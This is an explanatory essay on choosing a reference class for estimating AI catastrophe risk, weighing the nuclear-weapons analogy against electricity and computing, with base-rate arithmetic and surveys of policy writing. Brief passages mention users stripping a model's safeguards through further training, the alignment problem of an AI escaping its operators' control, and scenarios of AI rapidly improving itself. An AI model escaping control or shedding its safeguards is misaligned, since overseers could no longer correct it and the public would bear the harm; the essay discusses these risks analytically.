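# Nuclear weapons or general-purpose technologies: which comparison should guide estimates of catastrophic risk from AI?

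## What is being compared, and what does a reference class do?

People estimating the chance that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause a catastrophe often start from the history of earlier technologies, but they disagree about which ones to use. Some start from nuclear weapons, which matter mainly because of the destruction they could cause. Others start from electricity and computing, whose benefits and harms spread slowly through the whole economy. This choice matters because the evidence about AI itself is recent and can be interpreted in several ways, and a forecaster with only weak evidence ends up close to her initial estimate.

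### Forecasting from past cases

Suppose a town plans to build a library for $10 million, and the council wants to know the chance that the cost will run more than 20% over. The council could study the drawings, the price of steel and the contractor's schedule. Forecasters call this reasoning from the details of the case the inside view. Or the council could take the outside view and forecast from the record of similar projects. If it finds records of 50 libraries, and 30 of them ran more than 20% over, it can start from an estimate of 60%. (These numbers are invented.) The 50 libraries are the reference class, the set of past cases that a forecaster groups with a new case to help predict its outcome. The 60% is the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred within the class.

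The outside view's large advantage is that it accounts for troubles planners tend to leave out because they cannot foresee them, such as a strike or a buried pipe. The record of 30 overruns already includes whatever troubles those builders met. But the outside view leaves out anything unusual about the new project.

Most careful forecasters therefore use both, starting from a base rate and adjusting it. Suppose a survey finds firm, dry ground under the site. Of the 50 past libraries, 25 had equally good survey results, and 10 of those 25 still overran. The council should lower its estimate to 10 out of 25, or 40%. The 60% was its prior, the probability before it considered the survey, and the 40% is its posterior, the probability afterwards.

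That adjustment moves the council to a narrower reference class. The 25 libraries on good ground are more like the new one, but the class is half the size. If the council keeps narrowing it (good ground, same architect, flat roof), it will soon have two buildings left, too few to give a reliable rate.

### Typical harm and tail risk

Overruns are common, so a sample of 50 libraries is enough for a usable estimate of how often they happen. Catastrophes are rare or have never happened, so a record without one is much weaker evidence of safety than it seems, as the following example of two hypothetical technologies shows.

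| | Technology A | Technology B |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern of harm | Steady accidents | One rare disaster |
| Deaths in a typical year | 100,000 | 0 |
| Yearly chance of a disaster that kills 1 billion people | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Expected deaths per year | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Chance of at least one such disaster in a century | 0 | About 1% |

Expected deaths are the deaths in each possible outcome multiplied by the chance of that outcome, then added up. One ten-thousandth of a billion is 100,000, so the two technologies are equally deadly on average. A single year of accident statistics would show that technology A is dangerous. With technology B, the chance of 80 years in a row without a catastrophe is 0.9999 to the 80th power, or about 99.2%. With a perfectly safe technology, the chance is 100%, so 80 years without a catastrophe would give people almost no help in telling technology B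 from a safe one.

Tail risk is the chance of outcomes far worse than the typical one, and all of technology B's harm comes from such outcomes. Two technologies with the same average harm may not be equally important. A society can insure against steady losses and learn from each accident, but a billion deaths at once might destroy the institutions it needs to learn.

Forecasters need fixed thresholds for tail outcomes. Tournaments that put such questions to specialists and to superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate forecasts on short-range questions) have used two. A catastrophe is the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction is a human population below 5,000. Technology B's disaster, which would kill roughly an eighth of the people now alive, would be a catastrophe but fall far short of extinction.

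### General-purpose and weapon-like technologies

Economists have studied general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and computing, for three decades. Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out three criteria for identifying them in 1995, and economists and economic historians still largely agree on these criteria, according to the political scientists Ding and Dafoe in *Engines of power* (2023).

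- Pervasiveness: many sectors of the economy use the technology, in many different ways.
- Continual improvement: the technology keeps getting better over a long period, because a whole line of research grows up around it.
- Further innovation: the technology prompts people elsewhere to invent things that work with it, and its full benefits arrive only once they have done so.

Factory electrification illustrates the last of these. Electric motors could drive each machine separately, but manufacturers needed better machine tools before that arrangement was worthwhile. Diffusion, the spread of a technology from its inventors into ordinary use, is slow partly because it depends on other people's inventions in this way. Diffusion is also uneven. By Ding and Dafoe's calculation, the United States had nearly twice as many computers per person as Japan in 2000–05, decades after the first personal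 computers.

Many important technologies are not general-purpose. Aircraft have improved continually and prompted other inventions, yet Ding and Dafoe exclude aircraft engines because their range of uses is too narrow. Aircraft are only dual-use, meaning they have both commercial and military applications. This is true of every general-purpose technology, but also of many technologies that are not general-purpose.

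A weapon-like technology is one whose main significance is the scale of destruction it makes possible. Nuclear weapons are the standard case. This category is looser than the economists' category of general-purpose technologies and has no agreed list of criteria. "Weapon-like" describes how bad a technology's worst use could be, while "general-purpose" describes how widely people use the technology. The definitions allow a technology to score low on both, as a zip fastener does, or high on both, and much of the argument about AI concerns whether it scores high on both.

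General-purpose technologies can also have large military effects. Ding and Dafoe wrote their paper to correct a tendency among scholars of military innovation to treat AI as a narrow advance, like nuclear weapons or aircraft carriers. They cite talk of an "AI arms race" as an example, and propose studying how electricity changed war instead. Armed forces used electricity in communications, fortifications, transport and the control of weapons, and electrified industry could produce more arms. These effects took many decades to build up, and no single electrical device accounted for them.

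### One case, many classes

The town council's library will also be a timber building, and only 4 of the 20 timber public buildings in the same records overran. The project therefore has two correct base rates, 60% among libraries and 20% among timber buildings.

Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Hajek writes in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it arises when we can classify an event in various ways and its probability can change with the classification. More data of the same kind will not solve it. The council could examine a thousand libraries and a thousand timber buildings, know both rates precisely, and still not know which one to use. Treating probability as a mere degree of belief does not help either, because the believer must still decide which facts about the building should affect her degree of belief.

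The philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that when a case belongs to two classes with different rates, and nobody has figures for cases that belong to both, we should not draw any inference until we have gathered information about the overlap. The council would therefore need to find out how timber libraries have fared. If the region has only ever built one, the council has to rely on judgment.

AI is in a similar position, with higher stakes and fewer records. It is a kind of software, a technology with military uses, a strong candidate for a general-purpose technology, and a technology whose developers have warned of disaster. Each description picks out a different set of past cases, and the rate of catastrophe may differ between them. Reichenbach would have a forecaster look at the overlap, technologies that are both general-purpose and weapon-like, but it is hard to name many. It is therefore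 unclear whether any reference class can be justified for AI.

### Both comparisons in the same hands

The comparison people choose does not always match how worried they are about AI. The public statements of Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, do not fit a pattern in which worried people compare AI to nuclear weapons and unworried people compare it to electricity.

In OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever used both comparisons, depending on how capable the AI system was. They argued that the world could not simply react to problems from future systems far more capable than any that then existed, because such systems might threaten humanity's existence. They gave nuclear energy as the commonly used example of a technology with this property, and synthetic biology as another. They expected that the world would eventually need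 something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that nobody diverts civilian material into weapons. Its counterpart for AI would inspect and audit any project above a certain threshold of capability or computing power, and could restrict how developers deployed the results. They placed the AI systems of 2023 below this threshold and judged their risks to be in line with those of "other Internet technologies".

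Altman returned to the nuclear agency in New Delhi in February 2026. In the transcript published as Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman* (2026), he expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA" to coordinate AI internationally and to respond quickly when circumstances change. He borrowed the institution without all of the policy that goes with it. The IAEA serves nonproliferation, the policy of keeping a dangerous technology in few hands, and Altman told the same audience that centralizing AI in one company or country could lead to ruin. He put more weight on resilience, the policy of making society better able to withstand and recover from misuse or failure. His example was openly available biological models that could help people create new pathogens, against which he wanted a defence involving the whole of society. Sharing control, he added, means accepting that some things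 will go wrong so that no one thing goes "mega wrong", by which he meant permanent totalitarian control. This is an argument about tail risk: he would accept more ordinary harm for a smaller chance of the worst outcome. (The worst outcome he had in mind was a political one, which a count of deaths would miss.)

Seven months later, on 2 September 2026, Altman told ministers of the G20 economies in North Carolina that keeping AI out of a country would be "approximately as bad of an idea" as refusing electricity a century ago, according to IANS's *Rejecting AI like rejecting electricity* (2026). But in the same talk he also warned of serious cybersecurity trouble, biological threats and too much concentrated power. Gizmodo's *AI CEOs Try to Persuade World Leaders to Hop on Trump’s Anti-Regulation* quoted a sentence in which he promised constraints against "catastrophic risks" and added that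 he did not like everything people do with electricity either. Earlier that year he had described a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water and people buy it on a meter. This alarmed critics who wondered who would own the meter, according to Tom's Guide's *'People will buy intelligence from us on a meter'*.

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, used the same comparison at the same meeting and drew a different lesson about safety. He argued that countries should treat AI like roads, electricity and the internet, and that the greater danger was being left behind. Gizmodo also reported that he urged officials not to regulate "hypothetical, theoretical harm". Altman agreed that adoption was not optional but told the ministers that "worry is warranted", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders urge G20 to embrace AI despite risks*. Two executives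 can both compare AI to electricity and still hold quite different views of its dangers, so we can't infer a person's estimate of the risk from the comparison they choose.

### From analogy to calculation

Altman and Huang were using analogies, not calculating anything. An analogy is a likeness that a speaker points out to explain something or persuade an audience, and a speaker can pick a different one for each point. The IAEA is a good model for discussing inspections, and electricity is a good one for discussing what a country loses by going without a technology.

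Several analogies can also hold at once. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear technology for its irreversible risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its effects on work and productivity, and to earlier waves of computing for its pattern of spread, and treats the three as complementary. On this view, AI would be governable in its typical effects while still carrying an extreme tail risk. That description is coherent and may well be correct, but it does not yield a probability. Different base rates cannot all be right for the same event, so a forecaster who gets one number from nuclear weapons and another from general-purpose technologies has to choose between them or decide how much weight to give each.

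To turn a comparison into a reference class, a forecaster has to state a rule for membership, list every case that meets it, including obscure ones, define the outcome, and decide what counts as one trial. She should preferably state the rule before looking at how the cases turned out, since otherwise she can pick the cases that suit her.

This last decision is easy to overlook, but it can greatly change the estimated probability. The nuclear record up to 2026 can be counted as one technology that has not yet caused a catastrophe, as about eighty years without one, or as a much smaller number of crises in which a nuclear war could have started but did not. The facts are the same each time, but the number of trials ranges from one to about eighty. Electricity is a single case, so to get a rate from it, a forecaster must first use a membership rule to decide which other technologies belong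 with it (surely the steam engine and the computer, but perhaps also the printing press), and then count how many of them ended in catastrophe.

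## Why do some people compare AI to nuclear weapons?

People who compare AI to nuclear weapons mostly point to five shared features: harm on the scale of whole societies, steps that nobody can undo, rivalry between states, physical inputs that governments can control, and scientists who foresaw the danger before the technology existed. A forecaster can use these features to estimate AI risk only if they affect how likely a catastrophe is or how many people it would kill. Some of them describe current AI, while others describe systems that developers expect to build later.

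### Who makes the comparison

The best-known version of the comparison is a one-sentence statement from May 2023, in which hundreds of leading figures in AI declared that preventing human extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) cites the statement to show how quickly people began comparing AI to nuclear weapons after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. The signatories grouped AI with nuclear war by how bad the worst outcome could be. They gave no probability for either, and since they also listed pandemics, they did not necessarily think that AI resembles a weapon.

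Other people make more specific claims. In *Foreign Policy* in March 2026, the business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti argued that we are too quick to compare AI to the Industrial Revolution or electrification, and should consider it alongside nuclear weapons instead. Most of his parallels concern the early years of the two technologies, which he sees as marked by brinkmanship, market speculation and inadequate institutions. His argument is mainly about the present, and more about how likely a serious mistake is than about how large it would be. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) looks further ahead, to AI that surpasses people in every cognitive field. It adapts Cold War deterrence to a world in which rival states might each try to build such a system first.

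Some American officials have used the comparison to argue for developing AI quickly. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended that the United States race to develop advanced AI through a programme like the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. In February 2025 the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons (2026) gives both examples in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks the nuclear analogy has prevailed over about fifty competing analogies.

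### What the shared features would imply

A nuclear war could kill a large part of humanity with weapons that already exist, while the equivalent claim about AI is mostly a forecast. Klyman and Piliero think the differences between the technologies outweigh the similarities, but they count catastrophic risk among the similarities. They also noted in 2024 that AI had not yet caused mass deaths. In February 2026, more than 60 specialists met in Washington to discuss what AI policy could learn from the nuclear age. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), they regarded the catastrophic effects of nuclear weapons as certain and fairly well understood, and the risks of AI as uncertain, changing and spread across military and civilian life.

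A forecaster who accepts this first similarity should allow for outcomes far worse than any software failure so far, but the similarity doesn't show how often they will happen. Even their size is hard to estimate, because nobody can calculate what an AI system would do the way physicists can calculate what a warhead of a given yield would do to a city. *Today's AI Threat*, an essay from Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation, suggests that AI's dangers are more like nuclear winter than nuclear war. In a nuclear winter, smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests far from the fighting. Scientists are much less sure about that chain of events than about the blast, and on this view a forecast for AI should have a similarly wide range.

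The irreversibility argument applies partly to today's AI. Once a developer has put a model online for anyone to download, nobody can recall it, just as nobody can recall a launched missile. Klyman and Piliero add that users can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further on dangerous data. In this respect software may be worse than warheads, since the United States and Russia have dismantled most of the warheads they had in the 1980s. The other irreversible step, losing control of a superintelligent system, concerns future AI.

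An irreversible mistake is no more likely than a reversible one, but its risk accumulates. Suppose that a downloadable model creates a 0.2% chance of catastrophe each year. If the developer could withdraw it after one year, the total risk would be 0.2%. If nobody can ever withdraw it, the risk over 30 years is about 6%. (The figures are invented, and the second is too high if defences improve in the meantime.)

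States are clearly rivals in AI today. According to the Federation of American Scientists, investment in AI data centres has passed $400 billion, while the Manhattan Project cost less than $50 billion. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that researchers tend to resist calling the whole competition an "arms race", because AI has so many uses outside the military, but they accept that military uses of AI could set one off.

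Rivalry would raise the probability of a catastrophe if it led developers to skip precautions. Stafford and colleagues (2022), whose work is included in Hatz's review, model a technology race that combines the fear that drives an arms race with the uncertainty of a patent race. In this model, closely matched competitors are particularly dangerous, and spending on safety can even increase the risk because it encourages developers to deploy less mature systems sooner.

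But nuclear rivalry also produced restraint. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz also covers, argue that the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw a benefit in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Tallarita (2026) writes in *Why would anyone build it?* that the bomb has plausibly made another world war less likely, because a direct war between nuclear powers could be suicidal. Rivalry over AI could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending partly on whether the rivals come to feel equally vulnerable. Boudreaux and colleagues doubt that the major powers will reach a broad agreement on AI before they share some idea of what stability would mean.

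### Chips and fissile material

A bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and an advanced AI model needs large numbers of specialized chips. Few countries can make these materials or chips. Klyman and Piliero call this a fortunate similarity. It is the only one of the five features that would make a catastrophe less likely, because it could limit how many organizations are able to cause one. If each organization with dangerous AI had an independent 1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, the yearly chance that at least one would do so would be about 5% with 5 such organizations and about 40% with 50.

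Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, had this kind of control in mind when he criticized a US move to let Nvidia sell its H200 processors to China. "It's a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea," he said at Davos in an interview for Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). He made the comparison again that month, without "a bit", in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he was arguing against the claim that chip exports help America win an economic contest with China.

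Taken literally, the comparison is too strong. A chip is closer to a centrifuge for enriching uranium than to a finished warhead, since the buyer still has to build something dangerous with it. Amodei's argument depends on what the buyer could build. He worries about "powerful AI", which he defines as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to work alone for days or weeks, and able to run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 he thought such systems might be only a year or two away, or considerably further. He also wrote that nothing in the essay was meant to convey "certainty or even likelihood", so he is judging the stakes without estimating a probability.

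In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), military technology specialists Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison between chips and fissile material. They accept that one Taiwanese company dominates the production of the most advanced chips and depends on machines from one Dutch company. But they reply that smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of restricted chips into China, that Chinese companies can eventually learn to make their own, and that better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Uranium deposits, by contrast, are fixed in place, and no software can remove a nuclear bomb's need for fissile material.

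Supporters of chip controls have partial answers. Baker (2023) studied how states verified nuclear arms agreements and concluded that verifying an AI agreement might be no harder, provided that inspectors concentrate on hardware and governments prepare the methods in advance. Sastry and colleagues (2024) favour controlling chips but concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that nuclear technology has no parallel to the release of a trained model, which anyone can then copy. Horowitz and Kahn themselves accept that export controls gain time. Chip controls therefore probably lower the risk, but by less, and for a shorter time, than controls on fissile material do.

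### Scientists who saw it coming

Advocates of the comparison see a parallel between physicists' warnings before the first atomic bomb and the warnings of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two scientists whose work made modern AI possible. Hinton and Bengio are warning mainly about systems that don't exist yet. Between the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938 and the first atomic bomb test in 1945, some physicists understood that a bomb was possible and tried to limit the danger. Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to keep fission research secret and alerted policymakers, with limited or ambiguous success, according to a study by Grace (2015) cited in Hatz's review.

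Expert warnings are evidence, but their strength depends on how often experts raise false alarms. Suppose that 2% of new technologies could cause a catastrophe and that scientists warn about 80% of those. If they also warn about 8% of the others, a warning raises the probability of danger from 2% to about 17%. If they warn about 40% of the others, the probability rises only to about 4%. Szilard's case shows that scientists can be right about an unprecedented weapon, but estimating the rate of false alarms would also require a list of the warnings that turned out to be wrong.

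Szilard also had a firmer basis for worry than today's AI scientists do. He was thinking about a chain reaction, a specific mechanism that physicists could test in a laboratory. AI researchers disagree about how a disaster would happen and whether one is likely.

Forecasters should give somewhat less weight to warnings from people who stand to gain from them, though such warnings can still be true. Matias's *Strange Stability* (2026) discusses a book of the same name by Benjamin Wilson, a historian of science at Harvard. In Wilson's account, Cold War experts gained money and power by advising the government and campaigning for arms control in public while working privately for weapons makers.

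Scientists built the atomic bomb even though they knew it could wipe out humanity. Tallarita looked for their reasons in Richard Rhodes's history of the Manhattan Project and found them much like those that AI developers give today. He concludes that people will very probably build superintelligence if it is feasible. If he is right, forecasters should not treat warnings as a reason to expect developers to stop in time.

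### Lessons without a base rate

Researchers draw many lessons from the nuclear precedent even where AI doesn't closely resemble nuclear weapons. Hatz reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to advise on AI. She searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the web for English-language articles and reports, then checked their reference lists for more. Each work had to focus on the risks or governance of AI, draw explicitly on a nuclear case or theory rather than only discuss the analogy, and make recommendations. Her sample is a good guide to how researchers use the precedent, but it can't show how many of them think the comparison is sound, because it leaves out people who dismiss it in a paragraph.

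She sorted the works into four groups by problem area. One covers the early development of a transformative technology, especially the years around 1945. Another covers international security, including deterrence and competition between states. A third is about whether international bodies such as the IAEA could serve as models for AI. The newest covers domestic safety regulation and draws on the oversight of nuclear power plants and other risky industries such as aviation.

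Hatz's main finding is that many uses of the nuclear precedent do not require AI and nuclear weapons to be very similar, although critics of the analogy usually point to their differences. People can use the vocabulary of nuclear strategy to describe competition over AI, including how it differs from nuclear competition. The bold proposals of the 1940s also make it easier to discuss equally bold ones now. Past failures are useful too. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Soviet spies also got through the Manhattan Project's security, and Ord (2022) infers from this that an AI developer could not count on a long lead over its rivals in which to work on safety.

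This is a good defence of drawing lessons, but it does not justify borrowing a base rate. Suppose the town council planning a library hears that a bridge went over budget because its contractor went bankrupt. It would be sensible for the council to check its own contractor's finances, but a mistake to add the bridge to its list of 50 libraries and recalculate the rate of overruns. The lesson applies because a library's contractor can also run out of money, however else bridges and libraries differ. Those differences could make the recalculated rate wrong, though, because a rate depends on everything that affects how often overruns happen.

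Ord's lesson about spies likewise requires only that secrets leak from AI companies as they leaked from Los Alamos. A forecaster could use the frequency of nuclear catastrophe to estimate the risk from AI only if AI resembled nuclear weapons in who controls it, how many people can use it, how quickly it changes and what prevents its misuse. Critics find the greatest differences in these respects. Forecasters also have only one nuclear age to learn from, as Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) caution in another work that Hatz covers.

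### Objections to the likeness

Horowitz and Kahn argue that AI is a general-purpose technology and "not a weapon at all". Splitting the atom has peaceful uses, but nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and weapons remain the most politically important application. Most uses of AI, however, are likely to be commercial. This is a strong objection to treating ordinary AI use as dangerous. It is a weaker objection to the claim about tail risk, because the worst use could do just as much damage however many other uses are harmless.

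AI's generality may even make a catastrophe harder to prevent. A country can run a nuclear power station without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium, so inspectors can look for those two activities. Klyman and Piliero point out that no similar step separates peaceful from dangerous uses of AI. The same system that helps chemists design a drug could help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

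Horowitz and Kahn also argue that nuclear weapons have a binary strategic value. A state either has one or it doesn't, and even an old, crude bomb changes how other states treat its owner. They say the value of AI rises gradually with performance, as it does for engines or aircraft carriers. If so, AI may give people more chances to notice and correct problems before the stakes become extreme, which would lower the probability of a catastrophe. Horowitz and Kahn concede that superintelligence might have a binary effect by giving its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. Superintelligence is what concerns Hendrycks and his co-authors, so the two sides disagree less about present AI than about whether a future system will cross some threshold.

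Even a real threshold might be hard to detect. In 1949 American and British aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the first Soviet bomb test. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, defence analyst Iskander Rehman doubts that states will have an equivalent way to detect the first superintelligence. He also thinks powerful AI might take years to change the balance of power, whereas everyone could see what had happened at Hiroshima. Slow change would give governments time to respond, but a government that cannot tell how far ahead its rival is may prepare for the worst.

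Another difference is that governments built the bomb and still control it, while private companies lead the development of AI. By Klyman and Piliero's count, companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments produced 2. The risk of misuse is probably higher than it would be under a state monopoly, because there are more developers and they face commercial pressure to sell widely. But private ownership may not last. Rehman notes that Abraham Lincoln nationalized the telegraph network during the Civil War, and that the American government could use emergency powers to direct AI companies in a war with China.

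Gibbons thinks the nuclear analogy is helpful in so far as it draws attention to the concentration of power. In the United States the president alone can decide to launch nuclear weapons, and the heads of the leading AI companies also make momentous decisions more or less individually. But a missile strike could kill multitudes within half an hour of the order, while the harm from releasing an AI model comes later, through people who misuse it. Gibbons quotes a recent *Foreign Affairs* article arguing that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful general capability that its users can improve. The chance of a catastrophe after a release therefore depends on what a very large number of users do, and nuclear history is of little help in estimating that.

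Gibbons also thinks the debate neglects safety and the Manhattan Project. Nuclear regulators require operators to show that certain risks stay below a set limit, and one work in Hatz's review, by Wasil and colleagues (2024), recommends the same approach for AI. Others in the review point out that AI poses special problems for regulators because its inner workings are opaque and its safety goals can be ambiguous. Several of the specialists at the Washington roundtable thought the Manhattan Project was a misleading model, since the most advanced AI work now happens largely outside government. The participants found that policymakers often don't understand AI models well enough to write precise rules, and that developers often don't understand nuclear operations or how leaders make decisions in a crisis. Gibbons wants to give the government time to deal with the threats from advanced AI, and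 a programme designed to win a race would leave it less time to do so.

Some critics of the comparison still accept part of it. In the podcast episode *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) discuss what we can and cannot learn from eighty years of nuclear governance about AI, a very different technology. They argue that for both technologies, domestic governance is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks. This is the kind of lesson Hatz defends, and it would hold whether the chance of an AI catastrophe were 0.1% or 10%.

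A further difference is that a bomb does not act on its own. Rehman writes that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. Even the doomsday device that people feared in the Cold War, which might have gone off by accident, was a simple mechanism. AI safety also involves controlling a system that might outwit the people who made it. Rehman finds no nuclear equivalent to this alignment problem, the difficulty of making sure that an AI system's values and actions stay compatible with what its operators want. No government wants its own AI to escape its control, so rivals have a common interest in preventing that sort of accident. The nuclear record contains no case of a weapon pursuing its own aims, so a forecaster who takes her rate from that record has to estimate the risk of AI doing so separately and add it.

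## Why do others compare AI to electricity and computing?

People who compare AI to electricity and computing expect its effects to arrive over decades, because people and organizations change more slowly than technology does. Many conclude that society will have time to notice harm and correct it. The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal", and they reject the idea of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent.

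The essay presents "AI is normal technology" as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice to treat AI as a tool that people can and should control. The prediction could be wrong even if the description is right, because AI could be a tool today and later become something else.

### Four stages, each with its own limit

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from the laboratory to everyday life into four stages. The examples and limits below come from Narayanan's slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, for a World Bank conference.

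| Stage | What happens | Example | What slows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | Researchers develop new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas |
| Innovation | Companies turn methods into products | An AI code editor | A capable model may still be unreliable |
| Adoption | Individuals start using the products | People making simple apps with AI | Users need time to learn, and risky uses need care |
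| Adaptation | Organizations and laws change to suit the technology | Extreme personalization | Firms, laws and norms change slowly |

Innovation is slowest where mistakes can do serious harm. The program AlphaZero learned chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop, because developers could not safely put more cars on the road until smaller trials had gone well. Narayanan and Kapoor expect more of AI's progress to resemble that of self-driving cars, since AI has already learned most of what it can from the internet and must now learn by doing. Slow adoption would then slow innovation too.

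Adaptation is the hardest stage to predict because it often requires many people to act together. In their follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the drawbacks of delaying its replacement are obvious.

### How factories adopted electricity

Narayanan uses the electrification of factories to illustrate adaptation. Thomas Edison had a working light bulb in 1879 and opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882. But an observer in 1900 would have found little sign that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network.

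Electricity barely improved productivity at first because many factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric one and kept everything else, including the layout. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove every machine at the same speed through shafts and belts. Owners stacked several floors around the engine and put machines where the belts could reach them, even if this meant moving half-finished goods back and forth. Later they gave each group of machines, and eventually each machine, its own motor. They could then build on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work.

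Electric motors supplied about 5% of the power that drove machinery in American factories in 1899, a little over half in 1919, and about 80% in 1929. In *From Shafts to Wires*, Devine (1983) places the whole shift between 1880 and 1930. He finds that electricity saved energy, but that its greater benefit was letting factories produce more with the same labour and capital.

Computing also took time to raise productivity. In the 1980s the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, according to the BBC's *Why didn't electricity immediately change manufacturing?*

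This history is good evidence that the benefits of a general-purpose technology can take decades to arrive. It is much weaker evidence about danger, because a technology can cause harm before anyone reorganizes work around it, as when bad wiring starts a factory fire.

### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish an AI system's capability from its power, meaning its ability to change its environment. A model that passes the bar exam has shown a capability, but a lawyer's job isn't answering exam questions. To have much effect on the world, the model also needs access, permission, equipment and people who act on its advice. Many of these limits lie outside the system, so in their view it could not remove them by improving its own design.

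People who compare AI to electricity and computing expect to have time to correct harm because, in their account, both benefits and risks arise when AI is deployed, and many people can intervene between a new capability and its effects. They give the example of a tool for predicting sepsis, which seemed accurate in the developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Such a failure is bad for patients, but hospitals can see it and respond before they trust AI with more decisions.

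They add that people become more powerful by using AI, so AI should be compared with people who use it. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) objects that this makes human superiority true by definition, since any improvement in AI also counts as an improvement in the team. In chess, people once thought that teams of humans and computers were better than computers alone, but since about 2013 the human partner has added nothing.

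Narayanan and Kapoor reply that most tasks are unlike chess, where a computer wins through sheer speed of calculation. They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Their critic thinks events have already disproved these predictions or soon will, and offers predicting protein structure as another counterexample. Human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy, while the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

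The distinction between capability and power is still useful, because a highly capable system with no access to anything can do little damage. But access can change much faster than the layout of a factory floor. A company can connect an AI system to its email, code and bank accounts in an afternoon.

### From slow change to a low estimate

*AI as Normal Technology* gives no probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome, the middle of the range of possibilities. Two forecasters can agree about the median and still disagree greatly about the tail. To get from their account to a low estimate of tail risk, a forecaster needs something like these four premises:

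- AI spreads slowly enough for people to notice harm while it is still small.
- AI systems fail separately, in different places and at different times.
- Defences keep up with attackers who use AI.
- AI's worst harms resemble those of earlier technologies.

Each premise is plausible but could be false. As an invented example, suppose a forecaster is 90% sure of each premise and treats them as independent. The chance that all four are true is then about 66%. If she puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1% when all four are true and 5% otherwise, her overall estimate is about 1.8%, and nearly all of it comes from the cases where a premise is false. Only very high confidence in the normal outcome would therefore lower the estimate much.

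### How quickly could AI spread?

Wiring a factory takes months, while a company can offer new software to hundreds of millions of people overnight. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) compares how long electricity, computing and AI each took to get from a breakthrough to a usable product. Electricity took fourteen years, from the Pearl Street station to the Niagara transmission line in 1896. Computing took six, from the microprocessor in 1971 to the first popular home computers in 1977. The paper also gives six years for AI, from the image-recognition system AlexNet in 2012 to OpenAI's language model GPT-2 in 2019. But GPT-2 was hardly a consumer product, and ending the count at ChatGPT in 2022 would make it ten years.

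Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is different from diffusion. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, but people need much longer to reorganize their work around a new tool. They concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

Their reply is more convincing about productivity than about danger. The AI Futures Project wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research and quickly becomes superintelligent. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) argues that the boldest adopters will set the pace, and that the most important adopters are AI companies, governments and armed forces. Hospitals may take years to trust an AI diagnosis, but an AI company can use its latest model in its own research immediately.

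The same group expects AI to start improving itself in a rapid loop within 2 to 10 years. Narayanan and Kapoor think outside limits would still apply, since even a very capable AI system would have to test drugs on patients and economic policies on real economies. The AI Futures Project answers that a system might learn much more from each trial. Teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the two decades of work on self-driving cars may reflect how inefficiently today's AI learns. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports a related argument that very capable systems might adapt themselves to each organization and solve their own deployment problems. If so, the history of electrification would be a poor guide, because electric motors could not redesign the factories that used them.

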